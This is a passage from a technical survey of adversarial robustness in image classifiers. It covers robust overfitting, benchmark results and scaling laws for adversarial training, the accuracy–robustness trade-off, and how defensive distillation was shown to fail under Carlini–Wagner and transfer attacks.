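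### Robust overfitting

PGD training can overfit gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

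The same thing happened on every dataset tested. The figures below are for $L_\infty$ attacks, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the others. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

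Many teams train to the end by habit, because ordinary deep networks usually keep improving, or at least don't get worse, when training continues for a long time. Measuring clean accuracy doesn't reveal a drop in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% while robust accuracy was falling.

Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting need different checks. A stronger attack on the training images exposes catastrophic overfitting, because the network has learned to resist only the weak attack. Robust overfitting has to be checked on held-out images, because the network still resists the attack on the training images, but this resistance carries over less and less to new ones. Both problems can occur in the same run. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training, but robust accuracy on test images still fell slightly after 30 epochs.

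To limit overfitting, Rice and colleagues recommend holding out some training images, measuring PGD accuracy on them after each epoch, and keeping the version of the network that scores best. With 1,000 held-out images, this gave a smaller CIFAR-10 network 53.1% robust accuracy, almost equal to the best it reached at any point (53.3%). They compared this with training to the end using several standard remedies for overfitting. Penalties on large weights gave 45–47%, blanking out random patches of the images gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Smoother learning-rate schedules produced smoother curves with the same decline, and larger networks were more robust but still overfitted.

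Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and the best version of the network reached an accuracy of 59.8%. Accuracy varied so much from epoch to epoch that the average at the end of training was only 52.9%, so the final network still had to be chosen carefully.

These results also showed that most of the apparent gain from TRADES came from when training stopped. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best point and got 57.7% under the same 20-step attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. The public TRADES code stops one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate, which is close to the best point. The weight $\beta$ remains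 a convenient way to choose between clean and robust accuracy, but a new method should have to beat PGD training that has also been stopped at its best point.

Selecting the network by its PGD accuracy on held-out images is now routine, as in Pan's 2026 experiments. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) names two further kinds of remedy, data augmentation and methods that favour "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. One common method of the second kind is adversarial weight perturbation. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies the update to the original weights. The 2025 paper also shows that robust overfitting is worse at larger perturbation budgets and fairly mild at 2/255, so a team defending against small perturbations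 may need little more than selection on a held-out set.

Some current methods use a second network to help train the main one. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between large, robust teachers trained in advance and small guide networks that learn alongside the main network. The guide learns from clean images and their labels, and the main network learns to give the same output on an attacked image as the guide gives on the clean version. *AdaGAT* adds a term that also pulls the guide towards the main network. This lowered the guide's clean accuracy and raised the main network's robust accuracy, perhaps because the guide's outputs became easier to match. The guide requires extra computation, but it is much smaller than the main network and, unlike a robust teacher, doesn't have to be robust before training begins.

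## What adversarial training achieves and costs

An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 gets about 95% of unaltered test images right, but none under AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 gets 44% of attacked images right, and the best one since then gets about 75%. Adversarial training therefore gives substantial protection, but still leaves many errors on a small and fairly easy dataset.

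### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The figures below are for AutoAttack at 8/255. All but the last row come from RobustBench as of April 2026. The last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, whose network is not on the leaderboard. WideResNet is a family of image networks, and the two numbers after the name give depth and width.

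| Year | Network | Images added to the standard 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
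| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer | 50 million generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Part of the rise came from better training methods. In 2022, a network with the same design as the 2018 network reached 58.0% when trained on the standard images alone. Much of the rest came from more training images. The 2020 design scored 57.1% without the extra photographs, almost nine points less than with them.

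Since 2021, the leading teams have mostly added images generated by a diffusion model, which is itself trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, to their training data. Wu and colleagues varied the mixture of real and generated images for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Trained on real images alone, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well. The extra images also seem to limit robust overfitting, since Wu and colleagues tested the last saved network instead of choosing the best one saved during training.

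Larger models and longer training added less. Under AutoAttack, the transformer had 71.3% robust accuracy with 85 million weights and 2,000 epochs of training. Enlarging it to 302 million weights raised this to 72.2%, while tripling the training time at the original size raised it to 72.5%. The 75.0% in the table came from training the larger network for 10,000 epochs.

MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. Adding it to the 2024 network raised the leaderboard score, which measures accuracy under AutoAttack, from 73.7% to 75.3%. But an adaptive attack that used BPDA to get past the new operation lowered accuracy to 73.1%, below the original 73.7%.

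On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the top entry on RobustBench has 75.2% clean accuracy and only 42.7% robust accuracy.

ImageNet results use half the budget, 4/255, and depend heavily on the choice of network. *EasyRobust* (2025) reports 49.1% clean and 23.1% robust accuracy for VGG13, an early design. The best result before 2024 was 78.9% clean and 59.6% robust. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) raised these figures to 83.9% and 71.0%, using a transformer with about a billion weights and a collection of more than a billion captioned web images.

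They limited the compute needed by training mostly on shrunken images with a two-step attack, then finishing briefly at higher resolution with three-step PGD. In a smaller trial that began with a one-step attack, the finishing stage raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%, and using three attack steps throughout did no better. The largest run still took about 12 times the compute of the previous best model, and would have taken about 250 times as much without the shortcuts.

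### Scaling laws and the plateau near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more compute could push the CIFAR-10 figure. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted the test loss, which combines clean and attacked images, to a formula:

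$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other values come from the fit. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but $E$ remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the generated images are, so a better generator lowers $E$.

According to the fit, the 2023 record-holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.6%, about a point more. Making a network half the ideal size takes only about 10% more training compute, which is worthwhile for anyone who has to run the model many times. The 2024 entry in the table followed the same formula with more compute.

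Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training images. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. That is nearly a billion times the computation used for their best network, which took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

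To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, they looked at the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the attack had made the image look like a different object.

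On average, the people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. If they also labelled correctly every image that the network did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

That agreement is weak evidence at best, because one figure is a very long extrapolation and the other comes from three members of the research team, who rated images designed to fool a network rather than people. The problem of invalid images is harder to dismiss. Networks lose points for failing to see a horse that people can't see either, and excluding such images raises the best network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. Faults in the benchmark therefore explain part of the gap to 100%, but most of the gap remains.

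The shared errors do not establish that robust networks see as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) covers 21 robust ImageNet classifiers and concludes that a robust classifier does not necessarily categorize images as people do.

### Compute, and whether the method suits large models

Adversarial training with the ten-step attack now standard on CIFAR-10 takes nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. The figure is probably lower than the eleven suggested by counting passes through the network because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights. Larger networks, more images and more epochs increase the total further. The speeds that Wu and colleagues report imply that their 10,000-epoch run took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors, for images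 of only 32 × 32 pixels.

People who say that adversarial training scales poorly sometimes mean that it takes too much computation and sometimes mean that large models gain little from it. The computation is a real obstacle for a team that can barely train a model once, because adversarial training can take as much computation as nine ordinary training runs. The multiple is lower for weak attacks on small images.

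In experiments on images, larger models have been more robust, provided that the training data grew too. This was unclear earlier, and in an article by LLNL, the US national laboratory where he works, Bartoldson says that a larger model "may have more vulnerabilities". When Wang and colleagues moved from a "large" transformer to a "huge" one, accuracy under PGD rose by only 0.2 points on the standard ImageNet training set, but by 2.2 points on a set ten times the size.

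Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar pattern across 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used black-box attacks with no limit on the size of the change, such as overlaid patterns, pasted objects and blur. The attacks' success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The two slopes were fitted separately, and models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so neither slope isolates the effect of data or size. Careful selection of images also mattered. Attacks on the best model, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time, slightly less often than attacks on models trained on about 155 times as many images. Most of the 36 models had ordinary training, so the study is stronger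 evidence for large models in general than for adversarial training.

Results for text are less favourable. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that, for every model studied, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders using adversarial training did. It forecasts that larger adversarially trained models might eventually favour the defender, but this has not yet been observed.

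### The loss of clean accuracy

*VanillaBench*, by Niklas Bunzel, measures how much clean accuracy 186 RobustBench models give up. For each one, Bunzel subtracts the accuracy of an ordinary reference model:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = \text{clean accuracy of the robust model} - \text{accuracy of the reference}$$

The answer depends heavily on which model is used for comparison, so Bunzel uses several. One is the best ordinary model on a public leaderboard. Another is an ordinary model of the same design as the adversarially trained one, which comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design and used a related one instead. The last column below leaves out these 94 models.

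| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average gap to best ordinary model | Average gap to same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |

The averages include many old models, so they overstate how much accuracy a robust model would lose today. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on average. The gap is 13.1 points on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100, so the loss is still large on harder tasks.

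The same-design column is biased in the other direction, because many of the robust models were trained on millions of generated images, unlike their ordinary counterparts. Generated images improve clean accuracy, so a comparison on equal data might well show a larger drop.

How much clean accuracy a robust network appears to lose depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. The robust 2024 network from the first table misclassifies 6.3% of clean images. That is only slightly above the 5.2% error rate of the one ordinary network on RobustBench, but over twelve times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model.

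These figures give a break-even attack rate if all errors are equally harmful and the ordinary model fails on every attacked input. Compared with RobustBench's ordinary network, the robust one loses 1.1 points on clean inputs and gains 73.7 on attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall if more than about 1.5% of inputs are attacks. Compared with the best ordinary model, the threshold is about 7%. Few systems are attacked that often, so adversarial training is usually worthwhile only if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

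### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the loss of accuracy is inherent in some data and not a fault of the training. *VanillaBench* cites this paper as the theoretical work on the question.

A version of their example has one strong feature and 900 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature leans towards the correct class by 0.1 on average, with noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise and gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can make the weak features lean towards the wrong class by 0.1 on average, and the same classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.2 is too small to flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that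 feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

A better classifier can't avoid this problem. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it has to be right in most of the cases where the strong feature is misleading, so it must side with the weak features whenever the two disagree. The attacker then creates that disagreement in all the other cases, which makes the classifier misclassify them. Tsipras and colleagues proved a general bound that, with these numbers, limits any classifier with 99% clean accuracy to 19% robust accuracy.

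The proof is sound, but it applies to data built in this way, and how closely photographs resemble such data is an empirical question. The conflict does appear in practice when the model and data are held fixed. It appeared in the TRADES experiments, and Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found it with another method in networks of two sizes.

However, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack can rise together when the data and the model grow. In the main scaling experiment of Wang and colleagues, clean accuracy rose from 73.0% in the smallest run to 83.3% in the largest, and accuracy under PGD rose from 52.5% to 68.2%. The TRADES weight also loses much of its effect when there are plenty of generated images. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% with no gain in robustness (71.2% against 70.7%). So much of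 the loss of clean accuracy in earlier work came from too little data.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang et al., 2022) objects instead to the definition of robustness. The usual objective requires a network to give the same output for every perturbation within the budget, even where the correct label changes. The invalid CIFAR-10 images show that the correct label can change within the budget, and a network that kept the original label for them would be wrong by human standards.

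These replies show that the conflict is smaller than the early figures suggested, but they don't rule it out. No robust model in *VanillaBench* matches the best ordinary model on its dataset.

### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the changes it saw in training, but its protection against other changes is partial and hard to predict. For example, Wang and colleagues list the ImageNet accuracy of several $L_\infty$-trained models against attacks in three norms, with budgets of 4/255 for $L_\infty$, 2 for $L_2$ and 75 for $L_1$.

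| Model trained against $L_\infty$ | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L, 104 million weights | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B, 88 million weights | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| Largest model of Wang and colleagues | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Scale helped here too, but even the largest model is wrong more than half the time under $L_1$ attacks. An attacker who can choose the norm does even better. Talluri measured an average gap of 23.5 points across ten CIFAR-10 models when scoring them on the worst of several norms.

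Training with a larger budget protects against larger perturbations but sharply lowers accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the best of four fast training methods gave 89.0% clean and 76.1% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255, but 71.1% and 32.1% at 12/255.

Patches and stickers fall outside the budget because they change a few pixels by as much as the attacker likes. Turning a black pixel white changes it by 255, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. Rotating or shifting an image moves its edges, which also changes many pixels by far more than 8. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which such movements fooled leading models, and other work in which changing hue and saturation cut the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks to below 10%. A person would recognise the object in all these images.

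A defender can also train on these changes, but the robustness gained may be narrow. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The improvement carried over to patterns with a different structure, but not to the same kind of pattern in new colours. Six people given a similar task stayed above 93% accuracy even with the heaviest patterns.

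To train a malware detector adversarially, the defender has to write an attack that edits programs without breaking them, and the detector is prepared only for the kinds of edit that this attack makes. Text classifiers have the same problem, because an attacker can reword a message in far more ways than any training attack will produce.

Small changes to images remain a problem for the newest kind of system, commercial models that answer questions about pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used long-known methods to alter images so that such models from four leading companies described something other than what a person would see.

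## Defensive distillation

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the defender has to attack the network throughout training. Defensive distillation needs no adversarial examples. The defender instead trains the network twice, and the result is as fast as an ordinary network and nearly as accurate. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made small changes to the same attack and succeeded against distilled networks 96.4% of the time.

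### Soft labels and temperature

Ordinary distillation compresses a model, for instance to fit it on a phone. A large "teacher" network learns from the usual hard labels, each of which names a single class. A smaller "student" network then learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities, called soft labels, which contain more information. For a badly written 7, the teacher might give 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", so the student also learns that the two digits can look alike.

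A well-trained teacher is often so confident that its soft labels are almost hard. Distillation therefore divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this is the usual softmax, which turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T=20$ the same logits give 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, but the class with the largest logit still has the highest probability.

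### The procedure and the argument for it

Papernot and colleagues wanted robustness and not compression, so they gave both networks the same design. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and save its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
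4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

They argued that hard labels push a network towards total confidence even when an image is ambiguous, and that soft labels would produce a smoother classifier, whose output changes less when the input changes slightly. They also calculated how sensitive the probability of class $i$ is to pixel $x_j$. Their result simplifies to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{T}\Big(z_i' - \sum_l p_l\, z_l'\Big)$$

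where a prime marks the rate of change as $x_j$ changes. Because of the $1/T$ in front, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive if the logits stay the same. Papernot and colleagues expected the weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1. They called this an intuition and said that it needed further formal analysis.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the logits stay the same. Training still rewards the first network for giving the correct class a probability near 1. If the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network can only do this by making its logits about 100 times larger. Their derivatives grow by the same factor, which cancels the $1/T$. The second network is trained to match the first network's probabilities at the same temperature, so it learns large logits too. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1,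 the softmax no longer divides these logits by 100.

Another reason for doubt is that, as the paper notes, the ideal second network would reproduce the first one exactly, so any gain in robustness has to come from imperfect training.

### The original results

Papernot and colleagues tested nine-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and several co-authors had designed earlier. JSMA finds the pixels that would do most to move the image towards a chosen wrong class, changes them by a large amount, and repeats, up to a limit of 112 altered input values. For each dataset, the researchers made 900 attempts, aiming each of 100 test images at all nine wrong classes.

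| Network | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled at $T=1$ | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled at $T=5$ | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled at $T=20$ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled at $T=100$ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature. The gradients available to the attacker shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. On MNIST, the attack had to alter about 14% of input values on average, up from 1.55%.

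In hindsight, these results contain clues that something was wrong. Distillation at $T=1$ gave almost no protection on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10, so the benefit came from the temperature rather than from soft labels alone. The distilled networks had also become extremely confident. At $T=20$, the CIFAR-10 network gave the correct class an average probability of about 99.6% on the images it classified correctly, as calculated from the paper's accuracy and confidence scores.

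The size of the drop in the gradients was itself suspicious. Between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, the probability of "cat" has to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, which it couldn't do if the gradient were $10^{30}$ times smaller than normal all the way along. Tiny gradients at the test images therefore meant that the output changed abruptly somewhere else, but they didn't show how far away.

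Papernot and colleagues considered an attacker who knew about the defence, but wrote that "it is not clear how he could exploit this". *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added a test with FGSM on MNIST. With a budget of 0.3, distillation at $T=100$ cut the attack's success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%. But FGSM also depends on the gradient, so this wasn't an independent check.

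### Why the gradient vanished

Suppose a network trained at $T=20$ gives an image logits of 200, 40 and 0, and the first class is correct. During training, the softmax divides these by 20 to get 10, 2 and 0, which gives probabilities of about 0.9996, 0.0003 and 0.00005.

After deployment, the temperature is 1, so the softmax uses the logits as they are. The second class now has a probability of about $e^{-160}$, or $3\times10^{-70}$. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds this probability to zero and that of the first class to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, with 1 subtracted if the class is the correct one. All three gradients are therefore zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

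An attacker who knows about the temperature can divide the logits by 20 before the softmax. The three values are then about −0.0004, 0.0003 and 0.00005. These are small, but FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the resulting pixel gradient.

Dividing the logits by 20 doesn't change which one is largest, so the decision boundary doesn't move. A perturbation that changes the logits from (200, 40, 0) to (110, 120, 0) flips the label. The same perturbation changes the scaled logits from (10, 2, 0) to (5.5, 6, 0), which also flips the label. The large logits hid the direction of the attack but didn't increase the perturbation needed to flip the label.

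Carlini and Wagner measured this effect on MNIST networks. The absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T=100$.

They also learned from the designers that the JSMA attack on the distilled networks had used the probabilities, which had rounded to 0 and 1. The usual version of JSMA uses the logits, but it also fails, because it treats every change in a logit as equally important. If changing a pixel raises the target class by 10 but raises a class with no chance of winning by 15, JSMA does not select that pixel. Distillation enlarges all differences between logits, including these irrelevant ones.

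Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before computing the probabilities it uses. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. At $T=100$, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and altered 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

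### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built a more general attack that doesn't need to know the temperature. It looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network choose a target class $t$. The $L_2$ version minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

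where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the target class is behind the leading class, so in the example above, with the second class as the target, it starts at 160. It reaches zero when the target draws level. The number $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target must get before the attack stops pushing. Because $f$ uses the logits directly, a saturated softmax can't hide the gradient.

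The constant $c$ balances the two terms. The attack searches for the smallest $c$ that produces the target label, since a larger $c$ makes the perturbation bigger than necessary. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and searches over $w$, which can take any value.

Carlini and Wagner chose this $f$ after comparing seven candidates. The usual training loss did worst, even on ordinary networks, because no single value of $c$ works throughout the search. Its gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large near the adversarial example.

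The attack also has versions for the $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ norms. The $L_0$ version runs the $L_2$ attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the $L_2$ attack fails. The $L_\infty$ version penalises only the pixels that have changed by more than a limit, and lowers that limit by 10% whenever every pixel's change is below it.

All three versions succeeded on 100% of images against networks distilled at $T=100$, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class.

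| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_0$ (pixels) | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had "added almost no value". This is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation increased the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ changes needed to fool the classifier by about 80%. But even the larger $L_\infty$ change, 0.023, is only about 6 steps on the 0–255 scale, below the usual budget of 8.

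They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST with networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. The distance the new $L_2$ attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

Carlini and Wagner said they didn't know why dividing the logits by $T$ made other attacks work again but not FGSM. According to *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), the targeted version of FGSM gets past defensive distillation. The arithmetic above suggests a reason. If the attacker wants the second class, the gradient of the loss for that class with respect to the logits is (1, −1, 0), which is far from zero. The attack works only if the software calculates the softmax and the logarithm in one step, which avoids taking the logarithm of a probability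 already rounded to zero.

### Attacks that avoid the distilled network's gradient

An attacker can also ignore the distilled network's gradient and transfer adversarial examples from a substitute model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by a team that included Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped design the defence, tested this on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when applied directly to the distilled networks, but it succeeded at every temperature when the attackers used an undistilled substitute, even though this attack requires less access to the distilled network.

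Carlini and Wagner found that transfer works best if the substitute misclassifies the image with high confidence. An attacker can raise this confidence by increasing $\kappa$. Nearly every example transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at $\kappa=20$. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one took $\kappa=40$ to reach the same rate, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but didn't prevent it.

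The Boundary Attack is a black-box attack that needs only the predicted labels, not gradients or a substitute model. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used it to compare the distances to adversarial examples on ordinary and distilled networks. The paper reports squared distances. After taking square roots, the distances are about 8% larger for distilled networks on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10, which agrees fairly well with Carlini and Wagner's figures. The second round of training may have moved the boundary outwards a little on CIFAR-10, but by far less than the original results implied.

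### The 2017 extension

*Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017) accepted that both transfer and optimisation attacks could evade the original defence, and proposed a new version. The new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the oversized logits, and gives the second network an extra "outlier" class for suspicious inputs.

The first network trains in the usual way. The defender then runs it about 20 times on each training image, switching off random neurons each time, and measures how much the logits vary. This variation, $\sigma(x)$, is a measure of the network's uncertainty, and it determines the soft label for the second network:

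$$\text{outlier class: } \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}} \qquad\quad \text{correct class: } 1-\alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The training loss also has an extra term meant to protect against very small perturbations.

On MNIST, the new network had 97.28% clean accuracy, compared with 98.41% for an ordinary one, and labelled fewer than 1% of genuine images as outliers. Three attacks fooled the undefended network 90.8% to 96.0% of the time. Against FGSM and JSMA, the new network recognised or rejected a large share of the adversarial examples with an $L_2$ size below 4. The optimisation attack could still succeed at some settings of $\kappa$. Attacks transferred from other networks were about as effective as direct ones, which suggests that the new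 version masks its gradient less than the old one.

Papernot and McDaniel called this evaluation preliminary, and it covered only MNIST, an easy dataset. The extra class is also a reason for caution, because Grosse and colleagues had used a similar one in their detector, and an attacker who targeted the retrained network got past it every time. None of the three large re-evaluations described earlier covered the extension, so the case for it still seems to rest on this one test.

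### Whether anyone still recommends it

After these attacks, the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) acknowledged that defensive distillation did not significantly improve robustness, but still listed it as a good direction for research.

Most of the recent academic sources mention the failure. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the method "notable" but says that later research found critical weaknesses. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) says that distillation can't fully stop attacks. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that it needs to be combined with other methods, such as adversarial training. The case for including distillation in such a combination is weak, because the largest benefit shown for it is the modest increase in distance on CIFAR-10.

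*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) tested distillation and adversarial training, which reduced the success rate of attacks by 38% and 58% respectively. Distillation helped less against iterative attacks such as PGD, and the paper concludes that it is insufficient against strong white-box attacks.

Practical guides are less careful. MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures, has an entry on making models more robust. The copies in CIRCL's *mitre atlas course of action* and on PromptRiskDB suggest "adversarial training or network distillation", as if the two were equivalent, and don't specify which kind of distillation. By contrast, eCampusOntario's university textbook chapter *Mitigating Evasion Attack* lists three classes of defence that have held up (adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification)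 and leaves distillation out.

HEART's *How to Create Defenses*, a tutorial for a software library that tests image classifiers, still teaches defensive distillation with working code. It does warn that attacks may succeed against a defended model, and it says openly that distillation may only mask the gradients. But its test can't show whether the defence works:

- It uses 12 images, and trains the distilled network on the same 12.
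- The text mentions a temperature, but the code shown never sets one.
- The PGD examples come from an attack on the undefended network. The distilled network classifies 5 of the 12 correctly, but nobody attacks it directly.
- The last result, for a black-box attack, is the accuracy of the undefended network, apparently because the code uses the wrong variable.

A buyer of any product that relies on defensive distillation can ask for two inexpensive checks, both of which Carlini and Wagner recommend for defences in general. The first is a strong attack on the logits, and the second is a transfer attack using high-confidence adversarial examples from an ordinary network. A claim supported only by FGSM or JSMA attacks on the final probabilities has the same flaw as the 2015 evaluation of defensive distillation.

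### Distilling from a robust teacher

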